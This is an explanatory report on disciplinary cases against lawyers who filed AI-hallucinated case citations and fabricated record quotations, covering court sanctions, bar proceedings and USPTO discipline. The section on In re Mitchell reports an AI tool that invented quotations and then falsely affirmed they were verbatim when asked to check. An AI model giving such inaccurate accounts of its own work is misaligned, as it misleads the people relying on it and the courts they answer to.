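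Two California immigration lawyers, Mike Sethi and William Rounds, tried that explanation in an asylum case. According to the Ninth Circuit in *Lnu, et al. v. Blanche*, unlicensed law graduates wrote their firm's legal arguments, and Sethi and Rounds did not normally check the citations. Sethi signed an opening brief that cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The government's lawyers did not point this out in their reply.

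Rounds found the problem while preparing for oral argument. Sethi then asked the court to correct two "typographical errors" by substituting *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Those cases are real, but they have different volume and page numbers and do not support the points in the brief. At the hearing, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded within minutes that someone might have. The judges checked Sethi's briefs in two other cases and found more nonexistent decisions, including "Eduardo" again.

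Sethi and Rounds eventually accepted that their brief writers had probably used AI in violation of the firm's policy. The Ninth Circuit fined Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. It also ordered every lawyer at the firm to disclose any AI use in filings for two years, including the name of the tool. The judges attributed the severity of the penalties to a "repeated failure of candor" and wrote that a prompt admission might have led to a lesser penalty. They expected lawyers in this position to tell the court and the other side immediately that a citation was fabricated and how it got there, not just replace it with a real case.

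The order led to a second case, against Sethi alone, before the Board of Immigration Appeals, the part of the Justice Department that reviews immigration judges' decisions. The Board had made the ruling that Sethi's clients were challenging.

| Date | Who acted | Document |
|---|---|---|
| October 20, 2025 | Ninth Circuit | Recording of the hearing at which Rounds denied AI use |
| November 4, 2025 | Ninth Circuit | Decision in favour of the asylum seekers |
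| Between the hearing and June 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Show-cause order covering briefs in three cases |
| June 3, 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Order fining and suspending both lawyers, effective June 13 |
| June 15, 2026 | Disciplinary lawyers for the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security | Notice of intent to discipline Sethi, with a petition to suspend him immediately |
| July 1, 2026 | Board of Immigration Appeals | Immediate suspension order |
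| July 15, 2026 | The same disciplinary lawyers | Amended notice |
| September 15, 2026 | Board of Immigration Appeals | Unpublished decision suspending Sethi for six months, counted from June 13 |
| October 1, 2026 | Board of Immigration Appeals | The same decision, lightly edited and reissued as binding precedent |

This is reciprocal discipline, and much of it is automatic. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, Mullane (2026) explained for the Board that federal regulations require it to suspend a lawyer immediately once it receives a certified record of the lawyer's suspension by a federal court. The lawyer must also report the suspension. The Board then presumes that its final penalty should follow the court's, unless the lawyer shows that the first proceeding was unfair, that its proof was seriously deficient or that the same penalty would be gravely unjust.

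Sethi argued that he had not knowingly misled the Ninth Circuit and asked for a hearing on whether he had. He also argued that his clients would suffer. The Board relied on the Ninth Circuit's findings and found the claims of hardship speculative. It said it could reconsider if Sethi persuaded the Ninth Circuit to pause or lift its suspension.

A count of published rulings could include these briefs two or three times. The Board's decisions rely on the Ninth Circuit's account, so they are not independent evidence that an AI system failed. They do show the consequences of the error, since Sethi lost access to the entire immigration system for months over an error in one court. The Ninth Circuit also sent its order to the State Bar of California, which could produce another record.

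### When a referral is compulsory

Federal judges have wide discretion over referrals. Under their code of conduct, they should take "appropriate action" when they have reliable information that a lawyer has probably broken an ethics rule, which can be less than a report to the bar. The American Bar Association's model code for judges, which many states have adapted, is stricter and requires a report when a judge knows of a violation that raises a substantial question about a lawyer's honesty or fitness.

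Some states limit judges' discretion over whether to report lawyers to regulators. California law requires both the court and the sanctioned lawyer to notify the State Bar of sanctions of $1,000 or more, except those for failing to hand over evidence before trial. The Sethi and Rounds sanctions, at $2,500 each, were well above that threshold.

Other judges make lawyers send the referral themselves. Judge Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., told a lawyer to send the court's opinion to the Pennsylvania bar and to notify the court of any disciplinary proceeding, according to a list of court orders on AI kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray. In an Alabama criminal case on the same list, a judge fined a defence lawyer $5,000 and ordered him to file the decision wherever he held a licence. The defendant had lost confidence in the lawyer and asked for a new one, even though this would cause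 a long delay.

A referral also has to reach the right regulator. Clarke directed his clerk to send the *Couvrette* order to the Oregon State Bar, although Brigandi practises in California. Mooty avoided this problem by giving Harp 24 hours to list every jurisdiction that had licensed him.

No published figure appears to exist for how many referrals over AI errors lead to discipline. Bar regulators generally keep complaints confidential unless they bring formal charges, so a referral that ends in a dismissal or a private warning may never become public. Unusually, Mehta's instruction to report back gives the judge a way to learn the outcome.

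### The delay before a penalty

Disciplining a lawyer over a fake citation can take much longer than finding it. In *In re Nwaubani* (2026), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four neighbouring states, disciplined Eric Nwaubani over his briefs in an employment discrimination appeal. The judges hearing the appeal had found that one Supreme Court case he cited did not exist, and they ordered him to explain and file a new brief. He said he had meant to cite a different case, *Darden*, but the new brief did not mention it. His reply brief cited two more nonexistent cases.

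The court decided the appeal on May 9, 2025, but the disciplinary case took another ten months. A separate panel of judges sent Nwaubani a second notice, which mistakenly listed *Darden*, a real case, as one of the fakes. He argued that this mistake had denied him fair notice, and the panel had to address that objection. It also appointed a prosecutor and ordered full written arguments. On March 11, 2026, it publicly admonished him but did not fine or suspend him.

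Nwaubani consistently denied using AI, and the panel decided it did not need to settle the question because citing nonexistent cases broke the ethics rules either way. His replacement citations had little to do with his client's case, much like those in *Lnu*, yet he received a far lighter penalty than Sethi and Rounds.

May's case took about two weeks from brief to reprimand, partly because of his admission, while Hersh's took about five months. Delays like these limit what a disciplinary ruling can show about current AI. If a chatbot did invent Nwaubani's cases, the version he used was at least ten months old when the ruling appeared.

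## How bar regulators discipline lawyers for AI errors

Bar discipline usually takes longer than a court sanction and can be far more severe, because the lawyer can lose their licence.

### From complaint to public order

Under the Nebraska Supreme Court's disciplinary rules, anyone can make an accusation against a lawyer, called a grievance. The Counsel for Discipline investigates and, if the evidence supports a formal complaint, files one with a committee on inquiry. A lawyer who does not want to contest the charges can make a conditional admission of guilt, which needs the court's approval. Other states have similar steps under different names.

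Regulators first screen out grievances that would not amount to misconduct even if they were true. In the remaining cases, an investigator can ask the lawyer for a written explanation and documents, and can interview witnesses. Under the American Bar Association's model conduct rules, which most states have adapted, a lawyer who lies to the investigator or ignores a lawful request for information commits a separate offence.

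If the two sides do not settle, the regulator has to prove its charges at a hearing. In *Counsel for Discipline v. Glass*, a case about a county prosecutor's crimes that were unrelated to AI, the Nebraska Supreme Court appointed a referee to hear the evidence. The referee found that the prosecutor had broken the rules, and the court then had to choose the penalty.

The screening and investigation are usually confidential until the regulator brings formal charges or a judge approves a settlement. When a case settles before charges, both sides negotiate the wording of the only public document, so it can include claims that nobody tested at a hearing.

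Official records give little idea of what share of complaints end in public discipline. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Attorney Sanctions*, for example, lists public orders against lawyers since 1986 but does not count the grievances that ended without one.

### What a regulator has to prove

Regulators mostly charge lawyers for AI errors under duties that existed before chatbots. The table lists the usual duties, based on the American Bar Association's model rules.

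| Duty | What the regulator must establish | How an AI error can breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The lawyer did not apply the knowledge, skill and preparation that the work required | A lawyer relies on a chatbot without learning that it can invent cases |
| Diligence | The lawyer did not act with reasonable care and promptness | A lawyer files citations without opening the cases |
| Candour to the court | The lawyer knowingly made a false statement to a court or failed to correct one | A lawyer discovers a fake case in a brief and leaves it there |
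| Honesty | The lawyer engaged in dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation | A lawyer blames an intern for a chatbot's output |
| Supervision | A manager or supervisor did not make reasonable efforts to keep others within the rules | A firm lets its staff use chatbots and nobody checks the results |

Regulators can easily prove that a cited case does not exist, but proving what the lawyer knew is harder, and states differ on how much knowledge they require. Lawyers who say that somebody else used the chatbot still signed the filing, and they may have failed to supervise that person.

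### People v. Crabill

The earliest known bar case over AI-generated citations was in Colorado in 2023. The Denver Gazette's *Disciplinary judge approves lawyer's suspension for using ChatGPT to generate fake cases* described the suspension as apparently the first discipline for improper use of AI. Colorado's chief attorney regulator, Jessica Yates, knew of no earlier case in the state.

The lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, had been licensed for about eighteen months. In April 2023 his firm took on a client who had failed to answer a motion while without a lawyer and now faced a $31,350 judgment. Crabill had to write a motion to set the judgment aside, which he had never done before. According to the Colorado Supreme Court's *Stipulation to Discipline Pursuant to C.R.C.P. 242.19* (2023), an agreement between Crabill and the regulator, he said he had spent about six and a half hours adapting the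 firm's old motions. He then used ChatGPT to find more cases and "bolster" the draft, and he filed it on the evening of May 4 without reading those cases.

The next morning, while preparing for a hearing, Crabill tried to look up his case citations. At 10:02 he texted his paralegal, "I think all of my case cites from ChatGPT are garbage." The paralegal asked whether he had checked them, and he replied that he had not, "like an idiot". Ten minutes later the paralegal asked whether he would withdraw the motion. He said he had no idea what to do and was looking for real cases to show the judge.

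When the hearing began at about 11:09, Crabill did not mention the problem, so Judge Eric Bentley raised it. Crabill apologised and falsely blamed a legal intern. Six days later he filed an affidavit admitting that he had used ChatGPT.

Crabill and the regulator agreed that he had been negligent in relying on ChatGPT, but had acted knowingly when he left the motion in place and misled the judge. The penalty depended largely on that distinction. Under the American Bar Association's sanctioning standards, which Colorado uses as its guide, the negligence alone pointed to an admonition, while the knowing conduct pointed to suspension. If Crabill had told Bentley at 11:09 what he had told his paralegal an hour earlier, he might have received only an admonition, which is private, and the bar case might never have become public.

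On November 22, 2023, less than seven months after the filing, Colorado's Presiding Disciplinary Judge suspended Crabill for a year and a day. He had to serve 90 days, and the rest would not take effect if he completed two years of probation. *People v. Zachariah C. Crabill* (2023) lists violations of the duties of competence, diligence, candour and honesty.

The fake citations probably did not cost the client the case. Crabill filed a corrected motion on May 11, and Bentley denied it the next day because the facts did not excuse the client's failure to respond. Bentley said the fictitious citations were not the reason for the denial.

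### Ardestani and the California charges

Sepideh Ardestani's case shows that a regulator can seek a suspension without proving that the lawyer knew the citations were false or that AI produced them. On March 26, 2025, she asked a federal court to reconsider an order sending her client's wage claim to arbitration. Most of her citations were wrong, and two of the cases she cited did not exist. When her opponents pointed out problems with the citations two weeks later, she called the errors "minor" and "typographical".

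At a hearing in June, Ardestani suggested that she might have mixed in cases from research for a family friend. She later blamed inaccurate handwritten notes. In September, after finding that she had not been forthcoming, the judge fined her $1,500, which she paid the next day.

The bar case had more serious consequences for her. In the State Bar Court of California's *Stipulation re Facts, Conclusions of Law, and Disposition*, she admitted that she had failed to perform competently and had committed acts of "moral turpitude" through gross negligence. California law uses that term for serious breaches of honesty or trust, which can include breaches committed without intent to deceive. The presumed penalty for moral turpitude is disbarment or a suspension that the lawyer actually serves.

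California therefore based the presumption of suspension on the filing itself, and treated Ardestani's evasiveness as a reason for a harsher penalty within that range. In Colorado, the suspension depended on what Crabill did after he found the error. The comparison isn't exact, because gross negligence is worse than ordinary negligence and Ardestani's motion contained many kinds of error. Still, a California lawyer who files unchecked citations and immediately admits it could face a much more serious charge than a Colorado lawyer who does the same.

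The parties based the penalty on *Drociak v. State Bar*, a 1991 case in which a lawyer had attached statements his client had signed in advance to a set of factual answers, without asking the client whether the answers were true. They reasoned that Ardestani had likewise vouched for a document she had not checked, and they agreed on the same 30 days of actual suspension. The rest of her one-year suspension was stayed, and she received a year of probation. She must pass an ethics exam and take ten hours of training on technology, at least five of them on AI tools in legal work. The settlement lists 14 years without discipline, good character and the strain of caring for her seriously ill father as mitigating factors.

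Yet the settlement does not establish that she used AI, and it describes the cause of the false citations as still "unclear". Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that she denied AI was responsible, but the California Courts Newsroom's *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* (2026) presents her as one of three lawyers who had relied on generative AI. Counting her case as an AI error means inferring AI use from the kind of mistake she made.

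The other two lawyers face charges that the bar still has to prove. On March 30, 2026, it charged Steven Romeyn with lack of diligence and with moral turpitude for misrepresentation, over alleged AI misuse in a personal injury case. Two days later it charged Omid Khalifeh over a trademark suit. The six counts against him include incompetence, knowingly disobeying a court's rules and three counts of moral turpitude.

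Minnesota lawyer Faisal Ahmed has also agreed to a 30-day suspension. Vaquill's *Nebraska AI License Suspension* (2026) reports that he cited two nonexistent cases in a county court filing. As of early October, the state's supreme court had apparently not yet ruled on the settlement.

### Lake in Nebraska

Published accounts of Greg Lake's case give very different error counts. On July 31, 2025, Lake, an Omaha lawyer, filed a brief for a husband appealing the terms of a divorce. Local television reported the opposing lawyer's count, which was that 57 of the brief's 63 references were defective. The court's chart lists 20 authorities with problems and labels only four of them as fictitious cases. The others include real cases with invented quotations or misdescribed holdings, and a real statute with a false quotation. The legal publisher Mealey's accurately described the 20 as "fictitious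 or inaccurate" in *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer; Explanation For Errors 'Lacks Credibility'* (2026).

Lake's explanations changed as well. According to Vaquill, he first said that he had copied citations from Westlaw without checking them, and that his computer screen had cracked while he was travelling. He also claimed he had filed the wrong draft, and he denied using AI when the judges asked him directly. On March 20, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck the brief in *Prososki v. Regan*, dismissed the husband's appeal and referred Lake to the Counsel for Discipline.

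They did not decide whether Lake had used AI, because they held that the existing conduct rules applied either way. They also read the candour rule broadly, under which a lawyer can "knowingly" make a false statement by deliberately avoiding the truth or by failing to review a brief adequately. In Colorado, by contrast, the regulator treated Crabill's failure to check as negligence and used "knowing" only for what he did later.

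Lake's suspension was reported as temporary, not a final penalty, and a full investigation and hearing were supposed to follow. Vaquill cites the television station WOWT, which reported on April 15 that the chief justice had suspended Lake "until further notice". WOWT also reported that Lake had admitted in an affidavit two days earlier that he used AI, while arguing against a temporary suspension. Vaquill's staff could not find the order. Lake was not among the recent entries in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's list of sanctions as of June 30, and its *Supreme Court Opinions* showed no recent disciplinary ruling on him as of October 3.

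### Wilson in Ohio

On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson for ethics violations that went beyond fake citations. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Cleveland Metropolitan Bar Association had accused her of misconduct in five client matters. She owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, including a $625,000 malpractice award to a couple she had represented in a dispute over a roof and $7,500 for the citations.

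The AI charge came from a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. The city asked a federal court to dismiss the suit in April 2025, and Wilson filed a brief in reply. About two weeks later, the city reported that four cases in her brief did not exist and that some of her quotations were not in the opinions she cited. The judge told her to produce the four cases or explain why she could not. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that included none of them. At a contempt hearing, she offered three other cases instead, and she did not admit using AI until the judge asked.

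In October 2025 the judge imposed the $7,500 penalty and ordered Wilson to send copies of the order to her client, the Cleveland bar association and the state court where the suit had begun. By her disciplinary hearing in March 2026, she had paid nothing and had not sent a copy to the state court. The disciplinary board found that she had made an argument without legal support by citing hallucinated cases, and had knowingly disobeyed a court by failing to follow the judge's orders.

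### The duty to report another lawyer

Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who knows that another lawyer has broken a conduct rule must report it to the regulator if the violation raises a substantial question about the other lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness to practise. The duty to report requires actual knowledge, although a regulator can infer that knowledge from the circumstances.

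An opponent who finds a fake citation may not know enough to trigger the duty to report another lawyer's misconduct. The failed search proves that the citation is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the other lawyer was careless or dishonest. A single mistake that the lawyer promptly corrects may not raise a substantial question about fitness. The duty becomes clearer if the lawyer lies about the mistake.

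Colleagues often know more, but the model rule does not require them to reveal confidential client information. A partner who discovers that an associate has filed invented cases may therefore need the client's consent to report it, and the client may prefer to fix the brief quietly. The duty to report also covers only lawyers, so Crabill's paralegal, who knew about the fake cases an hour before the hearing, had no duty under this rule to tell anyone.

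California lawyers had no general duty to report other lawyers' misconduct until August 2023. They must now report crimes and several kinds of dishonesty, including reckless misrepresentation, if the conduct raises a substantial question about the other lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness to practice. The rule would not require them to report a lawyer who was merely negligent in using a chatbot.

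### Ontario and the United Kingdom

In two 2026 cases outside the United States, the heavier penalty seems at first to have gone to the wrong lawyer. A Toronto lawyer who lied repeatedly about using ChatGPT was suspended for six months, while a lawyer in the United Kingdom lost his registration even though his regulator did not accuse him of dishonesty.

Mary Hyun-Sook Lee, a Toronto lawyer, filed a written argument in a family case with citations that ChatGPT had invented. Mach (2026) reports in *'Out of character'* that the Law Society Tribunal, which hears misconduct cases against Ontario's lawyers, objected to her failure to check the document, and even more to her "repeated lies to the court and to the law society", but not to the use of AI itself. But Lee and the regulator had jointly proposed a six-month penalty, and the tribunal found her remorseful. She had practised for 30 years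 without discipline and had kept representing the client for free after legal aid withdrew its funding. The tribunal also considered that she still faced contempt proceedings, and it ordered her to pay the law society $10,000.

*UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) describes the case of Abishek Kumar, who was on the UK's register of foreign lawyers and already facing discipline over a criminal conviction for employing someone who was not allowed to work in the country. In March 2026 he used AI to draft his answer to the charges, and the answer contained misleading quotations and citations. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which was prosecuting him, pointed out the errors and referred him to an earlier High Court ruling on AI-generated citations. Kumar admitted using AI and supplied new citations, which were also of little use. He later admitted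 using AI to write an email explaining his first answer, and that email contained more errors.

The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck Kumar off the register and said that either the conviction or the AI citations would have been enough. But he would not have been before the tribunal without the conviction, so the case is weak evidence of what a lawyer with a clean record would face. It is better evidence of how a tribunal treats someone who repeats an error after a warning.

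| Lawyer | Faulty filing | Action on the licence | Approximate time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crabill, Colorado | May 4, 2023 | November 22, 2023: suspension, 90 days to serve | 6½ months |
| Ardestani, California | March 26, 2025 | April 6, 2026: court approved settlement with 30 days to serve | 12 months |
| Lake, Nebraska | July 31, 2025 | Reported April 15, 2026: temporary suspension | 8½ months |
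| Wilson, Ohio | Spring 2025 | November 24, 2026: indefinite suspension | 18 months |
| Lee, Ontario | Spring 2025 | July 16, 2026: six-month suspension | 14 months |
| Kumar, United Kingdom | March 2026 | Reported September 2026: struck off | 6 months |

Kumar's case moved quickly because he filed the false citations with the tribunal that was already judging him. Wilson's took the longest, but the regulator also had to prove allegations about four other client matters.

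### What investigators learn that judges do not

In Lee's case, the regulator's investigation corrected an account that a judge had accepted. Justice Frederick Myers could not find several of the cases she relied on and asked whether she had used ChatGPT. She said no. After he ordered her to explain why he should not cite her for contempt, she wrote that her staff had used it without her knowledge. She apologised and promised to take at least six hours of training, and Myers accepted the apology.

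An investigator for the law society then asked Lee to identify the staff member. She declined to cooperate, but later admitted that she had prepared the document herself. No associate had worked for her since 2020, and no law student since the summer before. She also told the regulator that she had been short of time and had not known about hallucinations until Myers confronted her. Lee had been working alone and had used an unfamiliar tool close to a deadline, though her letter to Myers made the case look like a failure of supervision.

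Crabill's settlement also describes how the error happened. His brother had died the day before he was due to start at the firm, his supervisor left soon after he joined, many other people were leaving, and the area of law was new to him. Crabill said he had tried ChatGPT in April and checked its results with other research tools. Those results gave him confidence, and he later wrote that it "never dawned on me that this technology could be deceptive". If that account is accurate, he stopped checking after a few successful tests, so advice to try out a chatbot before relying on it would not have protected him.

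Much of this information came from the lawyers themselves, who had reason to seem overworked or naive rather than dishonest. Crabill told the regulator that he "imagines" he read the cases in his original templates, but he did not identify any. His text messages are stronger evidence because he wrote them before he had a disciplinary case to defend.

An investigation can also end without finding the cause. Ardestani never gave the court or the bar the legal pad that she said held her notes. The regulator settled anyway, because she had breached her duties by not checking the citations, wherever they came from. Regulators who can prove misconduct that way have little reason to examine the software. Even Crabill's settlement, which names ChatGPT, does not identify the version or reproduce the prompts that led to the fake cases.

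## How the US patent office disciplines its practitioners

Bar regulators mostly learn about AI errors from outsiders. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) could find such errors in its own files, because it receives the papers, runs the boards that decide disputes over them and, through its Office of Enrollment and Discipline (OED), disciplines the people who file them. But OED's orders against Anthony Matos in 2025 and Brian Mitchell in 2026 both concern papers from contested cases, where an opponent was also reading them.

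### Whom OED governs and how a case runs

The Office of Enrollment and Discipline (OED) has authority over every lawyer and agent who practises before the patent office, and over people who represent others there without permission. *Introduction to the Office of Enrollment and Discipline*, a talk by OED officials Kelleher, Harchick and Jaicks, describes the system. To register for patent work, an applicant needs scientific or technical qualifications and good moral character, and must correctly answer at least 63 of the 90 scored questions on a multiple-choice exam. Any lawyer in good standing in a US state can do trademark work without an exam, and the patent office keeps no list of those who do.

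After receiving a grievance or a tip from the office's own staff, OED can send the practitioner a request for information, a letter asking for explanations and documents. Practitioners must cooperate, and knowingly ignoring the letter breaks a conduct rule. The investigation is confidential.

After an investigation, OED can close the file, send a warning, negotiate a settlement or seek formal charges. A warning is not public and does not count as discipline. A settlement needs the approval of the USPTO's director, and the resulting order goes into an online reading room. Before formal charges can proceed, a committee of USPTO lawyers must find probable cause. An administrative law judge then hears the evidence. Penalties range from reprimand through probation and suspension to exclusion, which lasts at least five years. OED also refers fraud cases to state bars.

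Contested cases can be very slow. In one that predates ChatGPT, OED filed its complaint in September 2021 and the judge held a hearing a year later. The judge did not order exclusion until April 2024, according to the USPTO's decision on the appeal. Practitioners who settle avoid that wait but give up the chance to challenge OED's account. The fairness of the procedure is also in dispute. An Ohio patent lawyer sued the office in July 2026, alleging that it runs an unlawful "pay for play" system of discipline (Konnath 2026, *Patent Atty Sues USPTO Over 'Flawed' Disciplinary Procedure*).

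### How many cases end in a private warning

Kelleher and her colleagues included a chart of OED's recent work. Read in the order of the chart's legend, its figures for the four fiscal years, which end each September, are:

| Fiscal year | Warning letters | Published formal matters | Reciprocal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 | 28 | 8 |
| 2023 | 14 | 30 | 14 |
| 2024 | 12 | 21 | 7 |
| 2025 | 21 | 17 | 8 |

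The chart does not show whether the published matters include the reciprocal ones, in which OED disciplined a practitioner after another body had done so. If they do, only 9 of the 17 published matters in 2025 began with OED, compared with 20 of 28 in 2022.

The numbers are small, and much of the work is not visible to the public. Over the four years, OED sent 63 warnings and published 96 formal matters. 2025 was the only year in which it sent more warnings than it published cases. If a patent agent got a warning that year for filing a hallucinated citation, outsiders would have no way of knowing. The chart also omits grievances that OED closed without action, and it does not sort cases by subject, so it can't show how many involved AI.

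### The office's own signing duty

The USPTO imposes the signing duty through 37 C.F.R. 11.18, a regulation modelled on Rule 11 that requires the same reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts.

The regulation also requires a promise that Rule 11 does not. The signer certifies that all statements made of their own knowledge are true, and that they believe the statements they make on information from others. If a paper states, as something the signer knows, that a coating survived 500 hours in salt water, the signer vouches for the fact itself, not just for having had reasonable grounds to believe it. This standard is demanding for anyone who lets a chatbot draft technical text.

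In February 2024 Katherine Vidal, then the office's director, explained to its judges and lawyers how the regulation applies to AI (*The Applicability of Existing Regulations as to Party and Practitioner Misconduct*, Vidal 2024). She wrote that the signer has to be a person, so an AI system cannot give the certification. A reasonable inquiry can include finding out how the paper was prepared, asking whether that method could have introduced errors or omissions, and verifying every statement of fact and law. Simply assuming that an AI tool is accurate does not qualify. If a signer breaks the rule, the office can strike the paper, give it less weight, stop the party from arguing an issue or end the proceeding. It can also start a disciplinary case, and a knowing and wilful falsehood can be a crime.

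While many courts were writing new rules for AI, Vidal thought existing rules were adequate. The USPTO followed the memo with formal guidance on AI tools on April 11, 2024. The guidance reminded practitioners of their existing duties and created no general duty to disclose AI use. Examiners and boards therefore have no label they can use to decide which filings to check more closely.

### Hamlett v. Bronx Native and the Matos reprimand

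The day after Vidal's memo, the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, the office's tribunal for trademark disputes, issued a decision about a brief full of bad citations. Anthony Matos, a New York lawyer who had never handled a trademark matter, was defending the owner of a registered trademark that the other side wanted the board to cancel. In September 2023 he filed a brief arguing that an earlier agreement between the parties barred the challenge.

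Matos's opponent replied two weeks later and objected to three of the authorities Matos had cited. When the board looked into the objections, it found problems with four more. The table is based on the account in the USPTO's *In the Matter of Anthony Matos*, the order that later settled his disciplinary case.

| Authority in the brief | Who questioned it first | What the board found |
|---|---|---|
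| *Starbucks v. Ruben* | Opponent | Real case, but the quotation is not in it |
| *Cunningham v. Laser Golf* | Opponent | Real case that does not discuss the point |
| *E.J. Brach v. Gilbert/Robinson* | Opponent | No such case |
| *CEP Holdings v. Bieber* | Board | No such case, though the brief quoted from it |
| *U.S. Olympic Committee v. S. Industries* | Board | No such case |
| *Union Carbide v. Ever-Ready* | Board | Well-known case that does not discuss the point |
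| *Beck v. Manufacturers Hanover Trust* | Board | Real case with the wrong reference, on another subject |

The opponent had a strong reason to attack the brief but raised fewer than half of its problems. It also misjudged the worst one it found. It treated *E.J. Brach* as a real case and complained that it was irrelevant to Matos's argument. The board searched and found several cases involving E.J. Brach, but none against Gilbert/Robinson.

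At the hearing in December 2023, the judges asked Matos how he had found the cases. He said he had searched the internet and read blog posts and articles about them. He had not read the decisions, because he had no access to the publications that print them. He had also not corrected anything in the ten weeks or so since his opponent's reply. He later told OED that he had not known he could file a correction, and that he had asked for the hearing so he could deal with the citations.

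The board struck his brief but accepted the argument that the earlier agreement barred the challenge, so his client still won. The argument was sound even though the authorities cited for it were not. In the Oregon cases, by contrast, lawyers lost their clients' claims over fabricated citations.

OED's case ended on March 6, 2025, thirteen months after the board's decision. Matos admitted breaking the office's rules on competence, diligence, groundless arguments, misrepresentation and conduct that harms the administration of justice. He received a public reprimand and had six months to take two hours of training on generative AI in legal practice.

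### Whether Matos counts as an AI case

The training requirement is odd because Matos told OED that he had used a generative AI tool to learn how board proceedings work, but not to write any of the brief. OED did not contradict him. None of the violations depends on AI, and in the order he is faulted for failing to read the cases, however he found them.

The office has nevertheless used the case to teach practitioners about AI. Kelleher and her colleagues presented it under the question of what practitioners should do when using AI, but they repeated his denial. *Introduction to the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board (TTAB)*, a talk by the board's leaders Hieber, Johnson and McCormack, lists the case under "Fictitious citations and use of AI" and omits the denial.

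A reader who learns of the case from these talks could easily count it as a confirmed AI error. Even specialists have been unsure. *The Citation Snafu*, a post on a blog about ethics in intellectual property law, asked whether Matos had used AI, and took the training requirement as a sign that he may eventually have admitted it. His actual admission was narrower, and the order gives no other reason for the training.

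The citations do look like a chatbot's work. They combine plausible party names with quotations that appear nowhere, and the reference for *CEP Holdings* leads to a page of an unrelated case, much as the fake references in other AI cases do. Even if Matos's account is true, the error could still have come from AI, since the blog posts he read, which the order does not identify, could have been AI-generated. The case is best counted as suspected AI use, separately from cases in which the lawyer admitted using AI.

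This incident could also be counted more than once. One brief led to a board decision under the name *Hamlett v. Bronx Native*, an OED order under the name Matos and, according to Hieber and her colleagues, reciprocal discipline of the lawyer by a state bar. Someone searching by case name might not realise that these are connected.

### Rising numbers at the trademark board

By January 2026 the board's leaders regarded fictitious citations as a general problem. Hieber and her colleagues described both lawyers and self-represented parties filing papers with nonexistent cases and quotations. *US TTAB is doing more with less, but faces increasing AI hallucinations* (Robertson, 2026) reported that board leaders said judges and staff lawyers were seeing a growing number of such filings. Neither source gives a figure. The board also processed more appeals and disputes than ever in 2025, with a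 slightly smaller staff, so some of the increase may come from the higher volume of filings.

The board's published decisions could not supply the missing number, because so few disputes reach one. In fiscal 2025 the board closed 9,642 trademark oppositions and cancellations without a decision and issued final decisions in 190. That is about 2% of the total:

190 ÷ (9,642 + 190) ≈ 1.9%

Judges can also mention a fake case when they rule on a motion, so one could come to light in more than 2% of disputes. But in *Hamlett*, the final decision exposed four of the seven faulty authorities. If the parties had settled after the opponent's reply, the public file would have contained three complaints about citations and no ruling on whether any of the cases existed.

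The board relies largely on the parties to detect fictitious case law. Hieber and her colleagues asked anyone who discovers it to tell the staff lawyer assigned to the dispute. Outsiders could also check, because the board puts its case files online. A researcher could run an automated citation checker on the briefs from a sample of settled disputes to estimate how many contain invented cases. This would measure the problem better than waiting for decisions.

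### In re Mitchell

Mitchell's AI tools generated fake evidence rather than fake case law. He represented Magpul Industries, a maker of firearms accessories that had sued Mission First Tactical in a federal court in Pennsylvania over patents on ammunition magazines. The judge in a patent suit usually has to decide what disputed words in the patent mean, which is called claim construction. The main evidence is the intrinsic record, made up of the patent's text and its prosecution history. The prosecution history is the correspondence in which the applicant persuaded the patent office to grant the patent.

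The two sides set out their definitions of ten terms in a *Joint Claim Construction Chart* (2025), filed on April 2, 2025. Mitchell supported his definitions with 22 quotations from the patents' text and 26 from the prosecution history. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that 46 of these 48 quotations were false, including all 26 from the prosecution history.

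Many of them supported exactly what Magpul needed to prove. One dispute was about the tines, the prongs that keep a magazine's follower (the platform that pushes the cartridges up) from tilting. Mission First argued that at least one tine had to stay in continuous contact with the magazine's guide rails, while Magpul argued that occasional contact was enough. Mitchell's side of the chart quoted the applicant as telling the patent office in April 2014 that the design "does not require continuous engagement", but the applicant had never written that. Courts hold patent owners to what they told the office to get a patent, so a real statement of that kind could have settled the dispute.

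A lookup of case names would have missed all of this, because Mitchell's chart cites no court decisions. It attributes many of the quotations to an amendment dated December 11, 2014. That document apparently exists, since Mission First's side cites a response of the same date, so someone had to open it and look for the quoted words.

Mitchell told the judge, Karen Marston, that he had tried to check the quotations. He said he had uploaded the record to an AI tool and asked for supporting quotations, then asked the tool to confirm that they were verbatim and to double-check its work. The tool responded that they were verbatim. He then gave the results to a different AI tool, which "compounded the problem". He called both tools "top of the line", but Law360 does not name them.

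This was more effort than Crabill made, but every check used the same general kind of software that had made the error. The quotations were supposed to be word for word, so a simple text search of the uploaded documents would probably have exposed nearly all of them in about an hour.

Mission First's lawyer, Jason Jackson, said he was "kind of incredulous" and asked colleagues to check that he was reading the chart correctly. He considered the case worse than earlier ones, which had involved false citations rather than made-up evidence. He put the cost of untangling the errors at around $10,000, and Marston encouraged his client to ask for sanctions. Mitchell took full responsibility and gave up his leading role in the case, and Magpul brought in other lawyers.

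OED published its reprimand of Mitchell on August 27, 2026, almost seventeen months after he filed the chart. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026) describes it as the office's first discipline order over invented citations to a patent's own record. *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026) points out that the second tool failed to stop the errors from reaching the court.

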